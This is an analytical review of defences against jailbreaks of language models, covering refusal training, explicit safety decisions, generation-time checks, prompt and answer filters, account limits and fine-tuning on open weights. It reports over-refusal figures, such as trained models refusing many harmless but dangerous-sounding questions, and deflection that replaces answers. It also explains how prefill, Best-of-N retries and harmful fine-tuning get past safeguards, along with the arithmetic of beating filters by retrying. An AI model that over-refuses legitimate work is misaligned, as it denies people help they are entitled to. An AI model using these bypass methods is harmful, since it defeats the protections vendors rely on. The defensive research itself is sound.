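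The defence's effectiveness depended heavily on the training objective. With one objective, the success rate of an attack that forced a compliant opening and suppressed refusals fell from 89.3% to 8.5% on Llama 3.2 3B. Direct preference optimization, a more common method, left it at 72.6% with the same data. One possible reason is that direct preference optimization has no counterpart to the first objective's second term, so it can widen the gap between the harmful and harmless answers mainly by making the harmful one less likely, without making the harmless one likely.

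The success rate fell to 13.1% on Mistral 7B and 34.9% on Llama 2 7B. The attack closely resembled the training because both used compliant openings, and the researchers didn't test changes in temperature or hundreds of tries at each request. A success rate of 8.5% on a single answer could rise considerably over 100 answers.

The models still mostly refused harmful requests when nobody interfered with their tokens. Llama 3.2's refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 95.8% to 85.6%, but its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 6.2% to zero. It therefore seems to have replaced some refusals with deflections.

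The effect on harmless requests is harder to judge. Scores barely changed on four general benchmarks of 100 questions each, but few questions on such benchmarks sound dangerous, so the scores are weak evidence about harmless requests that do. A locksmith who asked a legitimate question and got an answer to a different one might not notice that the model had declined.

### Writing down a decision first

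ShallowDefend, from Ma and colleagues, uses the few early tokens that determine the outcome to make an explicit decision. The model first writes the user's likely intent and whether helping could cause harm, then a one-word decision, and then the reply.

In one version of the training, a simple rule rewards the model for deciding to refuse in a conversation known to be harmful or to comply in a harmless one, as long as the model also writes a reply. In the other version, a judge model scores the reply itself, and the model can also choose to redirect the user to something safe. The table shows how often the final reply was safe in multi-turn attacks and how often the model refused harmless questions from two test sets, XSTest and XSB.

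| Model and training | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies, human-written attacks | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
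| Qwen3 8B, judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

Ma and colleagues describe the rule's side effect as "somewhat higher over-refusal", which seems too mild, because Qwen3 refused more than three times as many harmless questions with the rule as without it. Both test sets use questions that sound dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer wrongful refusals, but people who work in medicine or security might see many.

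The study tested sampling settings directly by drawing 12 answers to each of 104 plain harmful requests across a grid of temperatures, top-p values and top-k values. It reports that the trained models sampled a decision to comply never, or in at most 0.2% of cases. Some Qwen3 models changed their decision in 20–30% of answers, but only between refusing and redirecting, both of which are safe.

However, the test could show only a small improvement, because even before training, models using the same format gave a harmful answer to at most 9% of the requests. Twelve answers per request are also too few to rule out failures that appear once in several hundred tries.

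An explicit decision to refuse also doesn't fully prevent a harmful reply. The researchers forced the model to decide to refuse, then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model resisted short prefills well, but its resistance gradually weakened as they got longer. Training gave Qwen3 little extra protection against long prefills.

### Checking the answer as the model writes it

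Any-Depth Alignment adds a check during generation without changing the model's parameters. Chat models are trained on text in which a few special tokens, called the assistant header, mark the start of the model's turn. Refusals nearly always come straight after this header. Zhang and colleagues found that reinserting the header partway through a harmful answer often makes the model refuse.

The simpler version of the defence pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It makes a temporary copy of the answer so far, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, it stops the real answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets the real answer continue.

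The other version feeds the header to the model and passes the resulting hidden state to a linear classifier, which labels the answer harmful or harmless without waiting for a refusal. The classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time on conversations held back from training. The same kind of classifier did worse with the hidden state of the last ordinary token, so the header seems to gather information that is otherwise scattered.

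These are the results for Gemma 2 9B. The first two columns show how often each defence stopped a harmful answer after a 500-token prefill, and the other columns show how often it stopped answers to harmless questions. MMLU is a general knowledge exam.

| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | MMLU | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
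| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Header and short continuation | 90.8% | 79.2% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Header and classifier | 100% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

In the XSTest results, the first two rows count the model's own refusals, while the others count only answers that the check flagged. The classifier's 0.4% therefore leaves out Gemma's own wrongful refusals. With the classifier in place, Gemma would still refuse about 14% of these questions.

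The results were similar on Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. The researchers could use only the simpler version on Claude Sonnet 4, where it restored the refusal rate to over 95% after a 500-token prefill. The classifier also cut the average success rate of four jailbreak methods on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, while a separate guard model takes nearly half a second to process a 10,000-token answer.

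The main experiments covered prefills, jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning, but not temperature or top-p. The classifier should carry over fairly well, since whether text is harmful doesn't depend on the settings that produced it. It may be less reliable at very high temperatures, where the text becomes strange in ways the classifier's training conversations probably didn't include. Some harmful text can also reach the user before the classifier's next check.

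### Filtering prompts

A vendor can also block harmful requests before the model sees them. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested this against Best-of-N, the attack that sends thousands of scrambled versions of a request. A second model reads each prompt, reasons about whether it is dangerous or looks like a jailbreak attempt, then answers "yes" or "no".

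The filter repeats this 25 times if the second model is Llama 3 8B, or five times if it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each "yes" adds 2 points and each "no" subtracts 1. The filter blocks the prompt if the total is positive, which happens when more than a third of the verdicts are "yes".

| Harmful prompts | Number | Missed with Claude | Missed with Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Best-of-N successes | 1,045 | 0 | 0 |
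| New variations that worked on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| New variations that failed on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Random new variations | 1,590 | 1 | 1 |
| Original requests, not scrambled | 159 | 0 | 2 |

Llama 3 8B was an effective filter even against harmful prompts that it had answered itself, so recognizing a harmful request seems easier for a model than refusing it. The Claude filter blocked none of 250 ordinary prompts, and the Llama filter blocked one, a question about meeting women.

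Repeated verdicts remove much of the filter's randomness. Suppose the second model outputs "yes" for a harmful prompt 60% of the time. A single verdict would miss the prompt 40% of the time, but a filter with 25 verdicts would miss it only about 0.4% of the time. If the model outputs "yes" only 10% of the time, though, the filter will almost always let the prompt through, however many verdicts it collects.

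The ordinary prompts weren't scrambled, so the filter may partly have learned to block odd spelling and capitals, which would be unfair to people who type badly. The harmful prompts came from attacks on a model with no filter, whereas a real attacker would run Best-of-N against the model and the filter together and keep whatever got past both.

### The arithmetic of filter errors

Armstrong and colleagues estimate that their filter would make Best-of-N about 500 times harder. This follows if the filter misses one harmful prompt in 500 and its errors are independent. If an attempt has a chance $p$ of getting a harmful answer from the model and the filter misses it with probability $m$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

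$$1 - (1 - mp)^k$$

The attacker needs $1/m$ times as many tries as before. This is a real obstacle, but it offers much less protection than "99.8% blocked" suggests, because the attacker can keep trying until the filter makes a mistake. The vendor would be far better off if the filter always missed the same 0.2% of requests and always caught the rest. The table compares the two cases for a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time.

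| Tries per request | No filter | New chance of a miss on every try | Same requests always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | 0.2% |

A test that sends each request once can't tell these filters apart, because both miss 0.2% of prompts.

Real filters fall in between. If an attacker resends an identical prompt, a filter that collects 25 verdicts will nearly always reach the same decision, so its errors are almost fixed. Best-of-N sends the filter a new text each time, which brings the filter closer to the middle column.

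The misses were concentrated in a few requests, however. With Claude, the filter missed seven of the 3,590 new variations, and these came from only four of the 159 original requests. Three were versions of the same request for racist abuse. That request probably accounted for about 16 variations in the two sets where the misses occurred, so the filter missed roughly one in five of them. The filter therefore makes the attack about five times harder for someone who wants that particular text, compared with about 500 times harder across all the variations.

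Some of these misses may be harmless, because text that is too garbled for the filter may also be too garbled for the model. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to get past both the filter and the model, but their figures support this only weakly. With Claude, the filter missed more of the variations that had failed on Llama than of those that had worked, but with Llama, it missed more of those that had worked.

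### Checking finished answers and limiting attempts

Filters can also read the finished answer. When Armstrong and colleagues switched their Llama filter to reading answers, it blocked only 760 of 1,000 that an automatic grader had marked as harmful. If all 1,000 were harmful and the filter's errors were independent, an attacker would need about four times as many tries as without the filter. Some of the 1,000 answers may have been harmless, since the grader can make mistakes too.

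The same answer filter did catch all three answers whose prompts had got past the main prompt filters. Three cases are too few to prove much, but they show why a vendor might use both kinds of filter. If the prompt filter misses 0.2% of attempts and the answer filter independently misses 24% of those, about one attempt in 2,000 gets past both.

Dedicated guard models did better in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Given the request and the first 500 tokens of the answer, Granite Guardian missed 0.4% to 4.4% of harmful answers, depending on the benchmark, and Llama Guard missed 5% to 9%. Llama Guard also wrongly flagged 13.2% of answers to the MMLU exam, which would be unacceptable in most products. Checking an answer every few tokens makes false alarms more likely, because each check could trigger one.

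Results for deployed systems are less encouraging. VentureBeat reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which prompt injection succeeded more than half the time within 200 attempts, even with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Injected instructions often look like ordinary requests, so they may be harder to filter than requests for a weapon.

The case for limiting repeated attempts relies more on arithmetic than on experiments. Suppose a vendor suspends an account after ten blocked prompts. With the filter that misses one prompt in 500 and the model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, each account has about a 0.02% chance of getting a harmful answer before the vendor suspends it. An attacker would need around 5,000 accounts to get one.

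The filter and the limit complement each other because the filter records failed attempts so the vendor can act on them, and the limit stops the attacker from retrying until the next independent mistake. But a limit on blocked prompts doesn't stop requests that the filter always misses, because they never trigger a block. The vendor would also have to count the model's own refusals.

Limits also affect honest users. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary prompts, a user reaches ten blocks after about 2,500 prompts on average. A person might take a year to send that many, but a business that sends requests automatically could do so in an hour. For such customers, looking for many versions of the same blocked request makes more sense than counting blocks.

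### What remains when the weights are public

Someone who downloads a model can run it without prompt filters, answer filters or account limits. They can remove Any-Depth Alignment just as easily, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because it is extra code around the model. They can also remove part of ShallowDefend. Its training stays in the parameters, but the written decision depends on a system prompt, and the user can delete that prompt or write the decision themselves.

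Recovery training, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and deflection all remain in place when someone downloads the model, because they change its parameters. They can still stop people who only adjust the temperature or ask many times, and deflection offers some protection against people who edit the logits.

These defences protect much less well against fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained the original Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. The version with recovery training did better in several cases but remained vulnerable.

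Even harmless fine-tuning can undo the protection. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma model for 50 steps on ordinary instructions, its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful prefill fell from 90% to 10%. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents could therefore lose most of this protection without noticing, since the model might still refuse harmful requests that come without a prefill.

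Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that keeps the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their original values. With this restriction, training on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. A vendor can impose the restriction on customers who fine-tune through its service, but anyone who has the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

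However, fine-tuning doesn't seem to erase a model's ability to recognize harm. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on harmful answers, their classifier still stopped about 90% of harmful continuations. The classifier is useful to a company that hosts customers' modified models, because the company can run it on its own servers whatever customers have done to the parameters, but it doesn't restrain someone who runs the model themselves.

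A developer about to release weights should test them under the conditions an attacker would choose, with no system prompt or filter, at several sampling settings, with many answers per request, and again after brief fine-tuning. If six training steps are enough to make the model reveal dangerous knowledge, better refusals won't make the release safe.
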